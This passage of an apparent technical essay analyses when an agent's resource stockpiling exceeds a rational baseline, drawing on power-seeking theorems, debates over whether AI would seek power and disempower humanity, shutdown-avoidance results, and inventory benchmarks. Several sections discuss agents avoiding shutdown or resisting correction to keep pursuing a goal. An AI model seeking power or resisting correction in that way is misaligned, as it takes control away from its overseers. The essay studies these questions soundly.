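The case in the second row comes closest to stockpiling. Money or computing power could put an agent in this position by raising its chance of success at any goal. The paper acknowledges that this is a considerable idealization, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

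Any agent that isn't completely indifferent would accept a small enough risk to reach a position of the second kind. The proposition doesn't include a limit on that risk, but we can calculate one for an agent that doesn't know its goal and has options whose values are independent and uniformly distributed, as in the POWER example. Such an agent should accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything to go from one option to two, but at most a 1% chance to go from nine to ten. In general, the highest acceptable risk for moving from *n* options to *n* + 1 is 1/(*n* + 1)², so an agent that takes the same gamble whether it has one option or nine isn't hedging sensibly.

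The paper also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

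An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal, so setting a baseline for an agent with an unknown goal requires an assumption about which goals are likely.

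### How far an agent would go

A central criticism in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) is that the theorems do not establish how far agents would go in seeking power. Thorstad examines the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process, and he separates three easily confused claims: that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue those means, and that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The argument needs the third claim, but the theorems support at most the first two.

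Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent can find a resource useful and still stop gathering it long before the supply runs out.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to counting states, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most permutations of the rewards favor entering it, and the threat seems easy to fix. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it abandons counting states, the method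 on which the original conclusion about shutdown depended.

Counting an agent's options can overstate how many it has, because a hundred tools that do the same thing are a single option, apart from any use as spares. POWER can account for this if the distribution of goals gives similar states similar rewards. Access to a hundred states gives a POWER of 0.990 if their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but only 1/2 if all hundred always have the same reward. The counting theorems can't make this distinction, because they permute the rewards without regard to which states are alike.

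Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by permuting its goals. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him prefer the robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, if developers train an agent on reasonable data, most permutations of its goals may never have been likely. This objection applies to an observer's predictions about an agent. An agent waiting for a goal should use the distribution of requests it has reason to expect from its owner. An office assistant that expects to edit documents or book travel has no reason to prepare equally for running a shipyard.

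*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers the earlier of Thorstad's papers and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that agents tend to preserve their options but denies that they tend to seek power. It concedes that a general proof was missing but defends what it calls a grain of truth. Its simpler propositions may look trivial, but so does the theorem that free information never hurts, which is useful even though information is almost never free. The paper adds that an agent able to bring about nearly any outcome would do well under nearly any goal, and that agents with a good chance of reaching that position would be tempted to try unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal. It argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

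That may be a good reason to worry about very capable agents, but it doesn't determine how much an agent should stockpile. The reply depends on what an agent gives up by making the attempt and how likely the attempt is to succeed, and the propositions leave both open. The paper says the probabilities generally can't be calculated without precise assumptions about the distribution of goals. According to the paper, its results would probably predict relatively little in a world where many agents compete, power is hard to acquire, and nobody can get close to all of it. Most agents that buy credits or reserve tools are in a world more like that one.

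### Waiting for a goal

The right amount of preparation can be determined if we specify when the agent will learn its goal and what it can earn in the meantime. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that must act before a human tells it the true reward function. The human knows the reward function from the start and reveals all of it at a random time *t*. Until then, the assistant can learn nothing more about it and cannot influence when the human reveals it. They compare the assistant to a ride-service driver waiting for a passenger. The driver doesn't know the destination yet but can wait in a spot that suits many of the likely ones.

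Once the assistant knows its goal, it should simply pursue it. The open question is what to do before then. Let *R̄*(*s*) be the reward in state *s* averaged over all the possible goals, and let *s*ᵢ be the state at step *i*. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant's expected reward, scaled to an average per step, is

(1 − *γ*) × E[*R̄*(*s*₀) + *γR̄*(*s*₁) + … + *γ*ᵗ*R̄*(*s*ₜ)] + E[*γ*ᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(*s*ₜ, *γ*)].

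This is the paper's Theorem 2.7. The first term is the assistant's average reward while it waits, and the second is how well placed it is when it learns its goal. The proof splits the assistant's future at the moment the human tells it the goal. Before then, the assistant can't adapt to the true goal, so only the average reward over goals matters. Afterward, it does as well as possible under whichever goal it has. The average of that over goals is POWER, apart from scaling and the reward at the moment it learns the goal.

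In two special cases, the best policy depends on only one of the terms. If POWER is the same in every state, the assistant should maximize the average reward. If the average reward is the same in every state, it should consider only the POWER it will have when the news comes, discounted more the later that is. Armstrong's agent fits the second case, because the rewards for each goal and its opposite average to zero in every state.

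If the human has the same chance *p* of revealing the goal at each step, the average wait is 1/*p* steps, and the assistant's problem looks the same at every step until the news arrives. Theorem 2.9 shows that the assistant can then find its best policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) × *R̄*(*s*) + *p* × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*)]

and the discount factor (1 − *p*)*γ*. This makes the problem much easier to solve, because partially observed decision processes are very hard to solve in general. Turner and colleagues recommend the constant chance for anyone who knows only the average wait, since it adds the fewest further assumptions.

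The weights (1 − *p*) and *p* are a little misleading, because *R̄* is the reward for one step and *V*\* is a total over the whole future. Writing *V*\* in terms of POWER gives the trade-off directly:

*R*′(*s*) = *R̄*(*s*) + (*pγ*/(1 − *γ*)) × POWER(*s*, *γ*).

At a discount factor of 0.95, the factor in front of POWER is 19*p*, so preparing is worth almost nothing if the assistant will almost certainly never learn its goal. An assistant with a 1% chance per step of learning its goal should give up at most 0.19 units of reward now for one more unit of POWER, and one with a 10% chance should give up at most 1.9.

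As the discount factor approaches 1, the total weight on future rewards grows without limit, so any losses the assistant takes while it waits become negligible compared with the value of having the right options forever. The widely applicable theorem about avoiding shutdown concerns agents this patient, so it applies where those losses matter least.

### A test in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested whether this way of scoring an agent rewards the caution people would want from it. They used two simple grid worlds, each with a goal square and something the agent can spoil on the way. In Options, the agent can get a crate permanently stuck by pushing it into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.

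The experiment compared two agents. An ordinary agent follows the best policy for reaching the goal square. A cautious agent gets the same reward for reaching it, minus a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. After ten steps, each agent learns its true reward function. Its score is the reward from those ten steps plus the most it can earn from then on, with a discount factor of 0.996. A reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 250.

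The true reward functions included 1,000 random ones. In Options the cautious agent scored higher on 780 of them, with an average lead of 15.6. In Damage it scored higher on only 493. Its average lead was 1.2, and its median lead was slightly below zero. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two worlds differ.

Another test used a reward function that gives 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the damage. The cautious agent led by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, which is unsurprising because its designers had built it to pass such tests. The result for the exact opposite reward function, which rewards the damage the agent had avoided, is more informative. The cautious agent trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage, so it had kept itself almost equally ready for two opposite goals.

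In Options, avoiding irreversible changes usually left the agent better off when it learned its goal later. Turner and colleagues compared the cautious agent with an ordinary agent, not with the best policy for the game, so the result doesn't show that it kept the right number of options open. The cautious agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, whereas the best policy would gain an ability whenever doing so was easy enough. Where useful options are easy to gain, an agent with this penalty may prepare too little.

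### How many options to keep open

Suppose an agent can keep any number of options open, such as licenses, reserved machines or supplier accounts, while it waits to learn its goal. Each open option reduces the agent's reward by 0.02 per step until then, and the agent can't reopen an option it has closed. When it learns its goal, it also learns how much reward each option gives per step. These rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. From the next step on, the agent uses the best open option forever. The discount factor is 0.95.

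The best of *n* options averages *n*/(*n* + 1) per step. From the next step onward this adds up to 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as much. Since the news comes with probability *p*, the *n*th option adds

19*p* × (*n*/(*n* + 1) − (*n* − 1)/*n*) = 19*p*/(*n*(*n* + 1))

to the expected payoff in each step of waiting, and it costs 0.02. If the news doesn't come, the agent faces the same choice again at the next step, so the best number stays the same. It is the largest *n* for which

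*n*(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.95*p*/(0.05 × 0.02) = 950*p*.

Theorem 2.9 gives the same condition, because the POWER of an agent with *n* options is *n*/(*n* + 1) and its average reward while it waits is −0.02*n*. The theorem requires *p* to be below 1, but the direct calculation also covers *p* = 1, where the agent is certain to learn its goal at the next step.

| Chance per step of learning the goal | Average wait | Best number of options | Expected payoff with 2 options | With 9 | With 30 |
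|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −7.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 9 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 step | 30 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 17.8 |

All three agents know equally little about their goals, but one should keep fifteen times as many options open as another. Thirty options is the best number for an agent whose instructions are due at the next step. If the instructions will take 100 steps on average to arrive, the agent would do better to keep no options and give up on the goal. An observer who knows only that an agent doesn't have its goal yet can't tell which situation the agent is in.

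Once the agent knows its goal, it needs only the option that turned out best, so its holdings should fall to that one option. An observer can later check whether they do.

The best number of options grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of the stakes to the cost per option. At *p* = 0.1, cutting that cost to a hundredth raises the best number from 9 to 96. The number grows much faster than the stock of credits did when needs followed a normal distribution, because each further option still has some chance of being the best.

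Patience has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best number of options to keep open at *p* = 0.1 is 21. Without discounting, the calculation sets no limit on that number if the agent will use its chosen option forever. But if the agent needs the option for only five steps once it knows its goal, it should keep only 4 open. An owner who assigns short tasks can therefore expect even a perfectly patient agent to keep a modest stock.

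### What the number depends on

The uniform distribution of worth is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that each option turns out to be either perfect, with a worth of 1, or useless. If the goals are easy to serve and each option has a 90% chance of being perfect, the agent should keep 2 open at *p* = 0.1, because the first will probably do. If the goals are hard to serve and the chance is only 10%, it should keep 22. The baseline therefore depends heavily on whether goals are easy or hard to serve, the same difference that prevents a complete ranking of positions by power.

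The best number of options also depends on the scale of the goals. If options are worth between 0 and 10 per step instead of between 0 and 1, and still cost 0.02, the best number at *p* = 0.1 rises from 9 to 30. For an agent that serves a business, profit might provide the common scale that a baseline needs.

The agent may also know when its instructions will arrive. If they will arrive after exactly ten steps and the agent must open all its options at the start, it should open 8, close to the 9 it should open when the wait is random and averages ten steps. If it can open options at any time, it should wait until the last step before the instructions arrive and then open 30. An observer would see the agent hold no options for nine steps and then suddenly open every one available, though it would only be following the optimal plan.

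An agent should keep fewer options open if it can reopen them later. Suppose there are 30 options, and once the agent knows its goal it can reopen any one of them for a single fee of 1. At *p* = 0.1, it should keep none open while it waits. Its expected payoff is about 12, compared with 10.6 for an agent that keeps nine open and can't reopen any. As with credits, the option value of holding something now depends on how hard it would be to get later.

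Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent's holdings don't affect when it learns its goal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that wanders too far may be hard for its owner to reach and correct. Suppose that keeping nine options open instead of two spreads the agent so widely that its chance of learning its goal from its owner falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per step. Its expected payoff is then 6.9 with nine options and 8.5 with two, so it should give up seven options to stay within reach. This reason lasts only until the agent learns its goal, and Turner and colleagues note that it may then prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing that goal.

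## Computing the reference policy for a given environment

An agent working through a long task has to decide repeatedly how much to hold, each time with a different amount in hand and different prospects. To judge all of these decisions, an observer needs a *reference policy*, a rule that gives the baseline in every situation the environment can produce. Computing one takes six steps: listing the resources and the ways to get them, describing how needs arise, fixing the payoffs, deciding what the hedger knows, solving for the best policy, and checking the answer.

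The policy specifies an action for each state. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) explains that the state has to contain everything that affects later costs and choices. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (2022) divides the state into physical resources, other facts such as prices, and beliefs about what is still uncertain. An observer therefore has to track what the agent has learned as well as what it holds.

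### Resources, needs and payoffs

The list of resources should include every way to buy, borrow, return or replace them, with prices, delays and limits. It should also include pack sizes, which can change the best stock. In the credit example that stock is 75, but if early credits come only in packs of 40, the hedger should buy 80. With packs of 50, buying 50 or 100 gives the same average bill of 100, so the baseline includes both stocks, even though they are far apart.

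The reference policy should also have the same actions available as the agent. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) shows that limiting an investor's choices can hide the value of information. It simulates a financial market that switches between hidden regimes, such as boom and crisis, and measures how much always knowing the current regime raises an investor's Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. The gain was 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.08, when the investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, and 0.28 when the investor could hold a separate portfolio for each regime. Limiting the reference policy's choices can similarly distort how much it stockpiles. If it could buy only 0 or 100 credits, it would buy 100, and an agent that sensibly bought 75 would seem to have too few.

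The next step is to specify the process that generates needs, including how much each job may take, whether jobs resemble one another, and whether the agent's own conduct changes later needs. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), a set of simulated supply chains for comparing inventory methods, includes scenarios in which shortages reduce later demand. Each period with a shortage multiplies customer goodwill, and with it average demand, by 0.90, while each period without one multiplies it by 1.01. Recovering from one shortage therefore takes about 11 periods without another, and goodwill tends to decline unless the supplier avoids shortages in more than 91% of periods. An observer who treats demand as fixed will underestimate the loss from a shortage and will usually set the baseline too low.

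The hedger should use the same payoffs, horizon and discount factor that the agent was given. If the agent wasn't told how many jobs to expect, the hedger shouldn't know either. Knowing the number can make a large difference, as the two-job calculation below shows.

### What the hedger may know

The simulator contains information that the agent could not have had, and a reference policy can be computed with or without it. A *hindsight optimum* uses the full record of how everything turned out. A *privileged* policy uses some hidden facts but not the whole future. In the credit example, it might depend on whether the need is above or below 50. A *fair oracle* uses only the information available to the agent.

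| Reference | What it knows before buying | Its stock | Its average bill | Apparent success of an agent that buys 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight optimum | The exact need | 50 on average | 50 | 25% |
| Privileged policy | Whether the need is above or below 50 | 37.5 or 87.5 | 68.75 | 40% |
| Fair oracle | The odds | 75 | 87.5 | 100% |

The last column gives the share of the reference policy's saving that the agent achieves. Savings are measured from the bill of 100 that an agent pays if it buys the average need. An agent that buys 75 makes the best possible decision with its information, yet it appears to fall short by 75% against the hindsight optimum and by 60% against the privileged policy.

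These references are also misleading about the hedger's stock. Compared with the hindsight optimum, the hedger seems to have 25 credits too many on average, the same flaw as in the "more than was needed" standard. At a late price of 1.25 the error reverses, and a hedger that sensibly buys 20 credits seems to have 30 too few. Compared with the privileged policy, the hedger seems to hoard in half of all jobs, with 37.5 credits too many, and to be careless in the other half, with 12.5 too few.

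*RetailBench* (2026) uses a privileged policy. It puts seven language models in charge of a simulated supermarket for 180 days and finds even the best runs far behind its oracle in final net worth. But Deb and Krishnan point out in *STOCKTAKE* (2026) that this oracle reads simulator data that the models never see. A perfect manager might therefore also have fallen short of it, and the gap alone can't show how much of the shortfall was avoidable. (They add that AIM-Bench, an inventory benchmark, computes its optimum from demand that has already occurred.)

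Reporting two references helps. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares its agents with an optimum that sees the hidden state and with a planner that has a correct model of the world but sees only what the agents see. No agent can reach the optimum without seeing the hidden state, but one could in principle match the planner. Some agents beat the planner because it is itself approximate.

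A fair comparison also requires the agent and the oracle to start with the same information. Suppose the oracle knows that needs run from 0 to 100, but the agent has only been told that jobs vary a lot. If the agent reasonably allows for needs of up to 200, it will buy 150 credits, twice the oracle's stock. The experimenter can either tell the agent the range or make the oracle learn it too, starting from a spread of possible ranges.

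*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, offers another remedy. It computes what a perfect Bayesian would believe about the other party after each round, and in one condition it gives those beliefs to the language model. The model still has to decide what to offer, so any remaining shortfall comes from how it uses the beliefs rather than how it forms them.

### Solving by formula and by working backward

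A formula is enough when the agent makes one decision or faces the same problem repeatedly. The critical fractile gives the stock for a single job, and Carroll and Toche's formula gives the savings target for a worker who may lose their income.

When decisions affect one another and the number of possible states is small, the observer can work backward from the last decision. Suppose two jobs arrive one after the other, and each independently requires between 0 and 100 credits, with every amount equally likely. Credits left over from the first job can be used for the second at no storage cost, but are worthless after that. The state before each job is the number of credits in hand.

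The calculation starts with the second job, which is the one-job problem except that the agent may already have *x* credits. If *x* is 75 or less, the agent should top up to 75 and can expect to pay 87.5 − *x*. If *x* is above 75, it should buy nothing early and can expect to pay (100 − *x*)²/50 for late credits. *V*(*x*) denotes this expected cost.

Now go back to the first job. If the agent starts with *s* credits and the job takes *D*, its expected total cost is

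*s* + (100 − *s*)²/50 + E[*V*(max(*s* − *D*, 0))].

The terms are the early credits, the late credits for the first job, and everything the agent still has to pay for the second. Because leftovers carry over, the total is lowest at *s* = 96.8. The hedger should buy about 97 credits before the first job, then top up to 75 for the second if it has fewer than 75 left. It pays 138.3 on average, compared with 146.9 if it tops up to 75 before each job.

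If only the horizon changes, the best first stock is 75 credits for one job, 85 if a second job has an even chance of arriving, and 97 if the second job is certain. The middle figure is lower than 97 because *V* counts half as much when the second job has only an even chance. An observer who used the one-job baseline when the second job was certain would judge the first purchase 22 credits too large.

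A computer can do the same with a table. If needs and purchases are in whole credits, it can try every stock from 0 to 100 for every number of credits in hand, and average over every need, in about a million steps per job. This soon becomes impractical with more resources. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Five resources with 101 levels each have about ten billion combinations.

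### When something is hidden

If the agent can't see part of the state, the observer can add the agent's beliefs to the state and work backward as before. Suppose the two jobs are either both small (0 to 50) or both large (50 to 100), with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Before the first job, the agent faces the same odds as in the previous example. After the first job, it knows the size of both, so it should aim for 37.5 credits if the job was small and 87.5 if it was large.

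Working backward now gives a first purchase of 86 credits instead of 97. A small job leaves many credits unused, but the next job will also be small and won't require them. An observer who knew how large each job might be but overlooked the link between them would set the baseline 11 credits too high.

Here one job resolves the agent's uncertainty. If the evidence were weaker, the agent would have to carry a probability forward, and the observer would have to solve the problem for every probability the agent might reach. A *Bayes filter* updates that probability in two steps: it accounts for changes in the hidden state since the last observation, then incorporates the new observation. Exact filters are feasible if there are few hidden states, or if the hidden state splits into independent parts. Six hidden factors with ten states each have a million joint states, but if the factors are independent,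 six filters with ten states each are enough.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses exact beliefs and backward induction to evaluate trained models that pay for information before they answer. It also compares the models with simpler rules, such as looking only two queries ahead or choosing all queries before seeing any result. These comparisons can show how far an agent's behavior is from the best policy and which shortcut it resembles. The same framework can handle an unknown goal, since Turner and colleagues' result lets us treat waiting for a goal as an ordinary decision process.

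### Large problems

When the space of states is too large for exact methods, the observer can look ahead by sampling. A computer draws a few hundred possible futures, tries each candidate purchase in all of them, carries out the one with the lowest average cost, and repeats this at the next decision. Alternatively, the observer can search among rules by picking a simple form, such as topping up to a target, and adjusting the target in simulation until the average cost stops falling. *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control* (2019) argues that every method for such problems belongs to one of four classes or combines them. Some of these classes look ahead, and the others search among rules.

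A neural network can also learn a policy from simulated experience. Training may take a long time, but the trained network runs quickly. In Barati and Hu's comparison, a trained transformer, the type of network behind language models, took 0.23 seconds per 30-period episode and earned 75% as much as a policy that knew all future demand. A method that sampled possible future demand from the correct forecast took 7.7 seconds and earned 95%. Speed matters little for a reference policy because the observer can compute it once and reuse it.

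### Why an approximate answer needs an error bound

Suppose the optimal stock is 75 credits, but an approximate method gives a reference stock of 60. An agent that buys 75 would then look like a mild hoarder. The observer would discover the mistake only by knowing how far the reference might be from the best policy.

*Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that any policy an agent could actually follow bounds the optimum on one side. If buying 75 credits costs 87.5 on average, the lowest possible average cost is at most 87.5. A clairvoyant agent can provide the other bound, since no ordinary agent can do better than one that knows the future. The clairvoyant pays 50, so the lowest possible average cost is between 50 and 87.5, which is too wide a range to be useful.

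Charging the clairvoyant for its foresight narrows the range. The charge must average zero for anyone who chooses without foresight, so that it leaves the original problem unchanged. In the credit example, the clairvoyant that buys *s* credits could pay an extra

*k* × (average bill at *s* − actual bill at *s*),

where *k* is between 0 and 1. For an agent that can't see the need, the two bills are equal on average, and so the charge is zero. The clairvoyant chooses stocks that suit the actual need, so its actual bill tends to be below the average for that stock, and it has to pay. With *k* at 0.5, its lowest average total is 79.2. With *k* at 1, it is exactly 87.5, which proves that no stock can beat 75.

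*Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) states that, in general, every valid charge gives a true bound, and that a charge built from the exact value of each state closes the gap. These values are unknown in a large problem, so the observer has to use estimates. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) concludes that if the gap is still small with these estimates, the policy must be close to optimal.

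The average bill is nearly flat around its minimum, so a stock that costs little more than the optimum can still be far from it. In the credit example, a stock that costs at most *g* more than the optimum can be off by up to √(50*g*) credits. If the reference policy buys 75 credits and the observer knows only that the lowest possible average bill is at least 79.2, the best stock could be anywhere from 55 to 95. Even with a gap of 1%, it could be anywhere from 68 to 82. A reference that is accurate enough for comparing costs may therefore be too rough for deciding whether an agent holds too much.

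Learned solutions need particular care because, as Peng and colleagues warn, training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best solution. They test theirs by computing the *Bellman residual*, the difference between the value the network gives a state and the value one more step of calculation gives it. Their residuals are mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001, with larger ones mainly near binding constraints. In a saving problem, a constraint can bind when a household has no money left and can't borrow, which is where a reserve matters most.

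If the residual is at most *ε* in every state, the estimated values are off by at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. A residual of 0.001 at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore allows an error of up to 0.1. Tests on a sample of states can't guarantee that the residual is at most *ε* in every state.

### Checking by simulation

The observer should then run the policy in the environment, through the same controls the agent uses, and compare the average payoff with the calculated one. A mismatch usually points to a missing or incorrect rule in the model.

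Policies should face the same random events, because differences in luck make the comparison less precise. For example, buying 85 credits is expected to cost 2 more per job than buying 75. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.9 if each policy gets its own 1,000 simulated jobs, and about 0.5 if both get the same 1,000. This works as long as the agent's choices don't influence later events.

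Finally, the observer should vary the inputs that are least certain. Suppose the late price may be anything from 3 to 6, and the largest possible need anything from 80 to 120. The best stock then ranges from 53 to 100. That range is the baseline, and an agent whose stock falls within it can't be called a hoarder on this evidence.

### STOCKTAKE

Deb and Krishnan designed their benchmark around a fair oracle. In it, a language model runs the purchasing desk of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total costs low. It starts with 80 units, and customers normally want about 20 a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Each unit in stock or on its way costs $1 a week, and each unit that customers want but can't get costs $20.

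Six hidden processes drive these costs: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves at random between normal and troubled states, and the model can't affect them. It sees only weekly indicators, some of them misleading. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high. Canal traffic drops by the same amount in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. If the canal was on watch the week before, the benchmark's transition rates imply that such a drop is a real closure with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, so even exact Bayesian inference leaves uncertainty.

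Because the processes are independent of one another and of the model's actions, six small Bayes filters can track them exactly. Each week the oracle updates its filters from the same report that the model receives, samples about 200 futures, tries a short menu of actions in all of them, and carries out the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan run it 20 times on each simulated world and average the costs. Their lower reference is a base-stock rule that ignores all symptoms and has a target of about 93 units, including those on the way. A model's score is

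skill = (cost of the base-stock rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the base-stock rule − cost of the oracle).

In one world, the rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26.

In July 2026, four models each ran one episode in each of 50 worlds, 200 episodes in all. Every week the models had to explain their order in writing, and another language model noted which problems they named.

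| Model | Mean skill | Worlds where it beat the base-stock rule | Hidden failures it named | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 88% | 0.40 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 88% | 0.42 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 87% | 0.32 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 84% | 0.32 weeks |

The models detected trouble about equally often but differed greatly in cost. Two did worse on average than a rule that detects nothing. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on the information they have.

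Models ordered both too little and too much. When Claude Sonnet 5 correctly recognized a jam at the port, it skipped an order and later counted 104 delayed units as a comfortable reserve while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units, with 117 already on the way. In the longest disruptions, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when it had correctly named a problem. But Deb and Krishnan caution against ranking models by this figure, because the problems that models notice tend to be the most severe.

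Their conclusion depends on the one advantage they acknowledge giving the oracle, which is that it knows the true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that port congestion lasts another week. The models have only a description in words. How much to order depends heavily on how long a disruption will last, so a model could name the right problem, misjudge its likely length because it lacked the probabilities, and appear to have failed at acting. The count of named failures doesn't settle this. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that listed all six problems every week would get a perfect detection rate. Giving the models the probabilities, or the oracle's beliefs as *TERMS-Bench* does, would distinguish poor action from missing information.

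Other differences put the oracle at a disadvantage. It considers only three order sizes (zero, four weeks or six weeks of expected demand), while the models can order any number up to 100. It also never buys the reports that reveal the state of the canal or the supplier. Deb and Krishnan call it a fair reference, not an optimum. A model did better than the oracle in 33 of the 196 scored episodes, and even the base-stock rule beat it in one world, which they left out of the skill scores. Luck explains some of this, but a better policy than the oracle's probably exists. They leave for future work a clairvoyant bound, which would show the most that any policy could improve on the oracle's.

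The base-stock rule is also easier to beat than it seems. It keeps ordering by sea in the last three weeks, when it is too late for the orders to arrive. This wastes roughly $270 per episode at normal prices, so a model can gain some skill just by not placing sea orders near the end. The 50 worlds also aren't typical, because Deb and Krishnan dropped worlds where the two references cost about the same and favored worlds with several problems at once.

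### A clairvoyant yardstick

Barati and Hu compare every method in gym-invmgmt with a clairvoyant benchmark, which is given all future demand and computes the most profitable plan. They run 22 main scenarios and separate "informed" methods, which are given the process that generates demand, from "blind" ones, which must estimate it from past sales.

A percentage of clairvoyant profit can be misleading by itself. The method of sampling futures earns 95% of that profit when informed and 66% when blind. The method is the same in both cases, so the 29-point gap comes from the difference in information, but an observer who saw only the 66% might blame poor planning.

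The clairvoyant's profit is still useful as an upper bound. Where customers don't react to shortages, the informed method earns 97% to 99% of it on average, so the method must be within a few percent of the best informed policy and is a good reference for informed agents. The bound is not very useful for blind agents, because the best blind policy could earn anywhere between 66% and about 95% of clairvoyant profit.

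The bound fails when customers remember shortages, because future demand then depends on what the supplier does and can't be fixed in advance. For this case, Barati and Hu use an approximate procedure that starts from optimistic and pessimistic guesses about demand, and they say the result isn't a certified optimum. The informed method earns 89% as much as this procedure, but we can't infer from this how far either is from the best policy.

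### Starting from a solved problem

An experimenter can start with a solved problem and build an environment around it, instead of computing a reference for an existing environment. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 3,300 environments this way in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, for about one to three cents each. A program draws the numbers for a standard problem, such as inventory control or vehicle routing, and computes a best result and the result of a simple default policy. A language model then turns the problem into a story with tools for an agent to use. The score runs from 0 for the default to 1 for the best result.

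In one environment, the agent supplies a hardware center with three products for six days. A shared truck carries six units a day, and any order costs 37.69 on top of the price of the goods. Backward induction over the three stock levels shows that the best plan earns exactly 45.01. The default policy, which relies on misleading forecasts, earns 22.74.

Computing the best result before running other policies makes errors easier to catch. Shen and colleagues replayed three policies twice in each of 80 environments. All 240 repeated outcomes agreed, and none exceeded the precomputed best result.

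But that best result assumes full information, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that must learn as it goes may be unable to reach it. In two of their eleven problem types, it cannot. In one of these, the agent opens sealed options one at a time and must accept or reject each before opening the next. With two options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, an agent with hindsight earns 0.667 on average, while an agent without it can average at most 0.625.

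In the inventory problems, missing information seems to matter little. Before the later training, the language model scored 0.98 when it had the whole problem in writing, 0.47 when it had to act day by day with all the numbers revealed, and 0.45 when it had to find the numbers itself.

However, these inventory problems don't yet test hedging. Demand is hidden but not random, and a single query reveals a product's demand on all six days, so a sensible agent asks about every product and then has nothing left to hedge against. To test how much an agent holds in reserve, the experimenter would have to leave some demand random after the query and set the top of the scale at the best result an agent can achieve without knowing that demand in advance.

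## Scoring an agent's stock against the baseline

Suppose an agent in the credit example buys 90 credits, 15 more than the rational hedger would. It may be hoarding, but it may also be cautious, misinformed about the prices or saving for another job. An observer needs to use several scores and look at more than one purchase to tell these explanations apart.

### Four scores

*Excess stock* is the observed stock minus the baseline, which is 15 credits here. It is negative for an agent that holds too little. If the baseline is a range, excess stock is zero for any stock within it. The observer can calculate it without guessing at the agent's motives, as the annotator had to in Zhang and colleagues' simulated town.

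Excess stock doesn't show how much the extra credits matter. For that the observer needs *regret*, the expected payoff that the agent loses by holding its stock instead of the baseline. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define regret for whole policies in the same way, as the best attainable value minus the value of the policy in question. For a stock *s* between 0 and 100 credits,

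regret = (*s* − 75)²/50,

and each credit beyond 100 adds 1. At 90 credits the regret is 4.5. The formula uses average bills because a single bill depends on luck.

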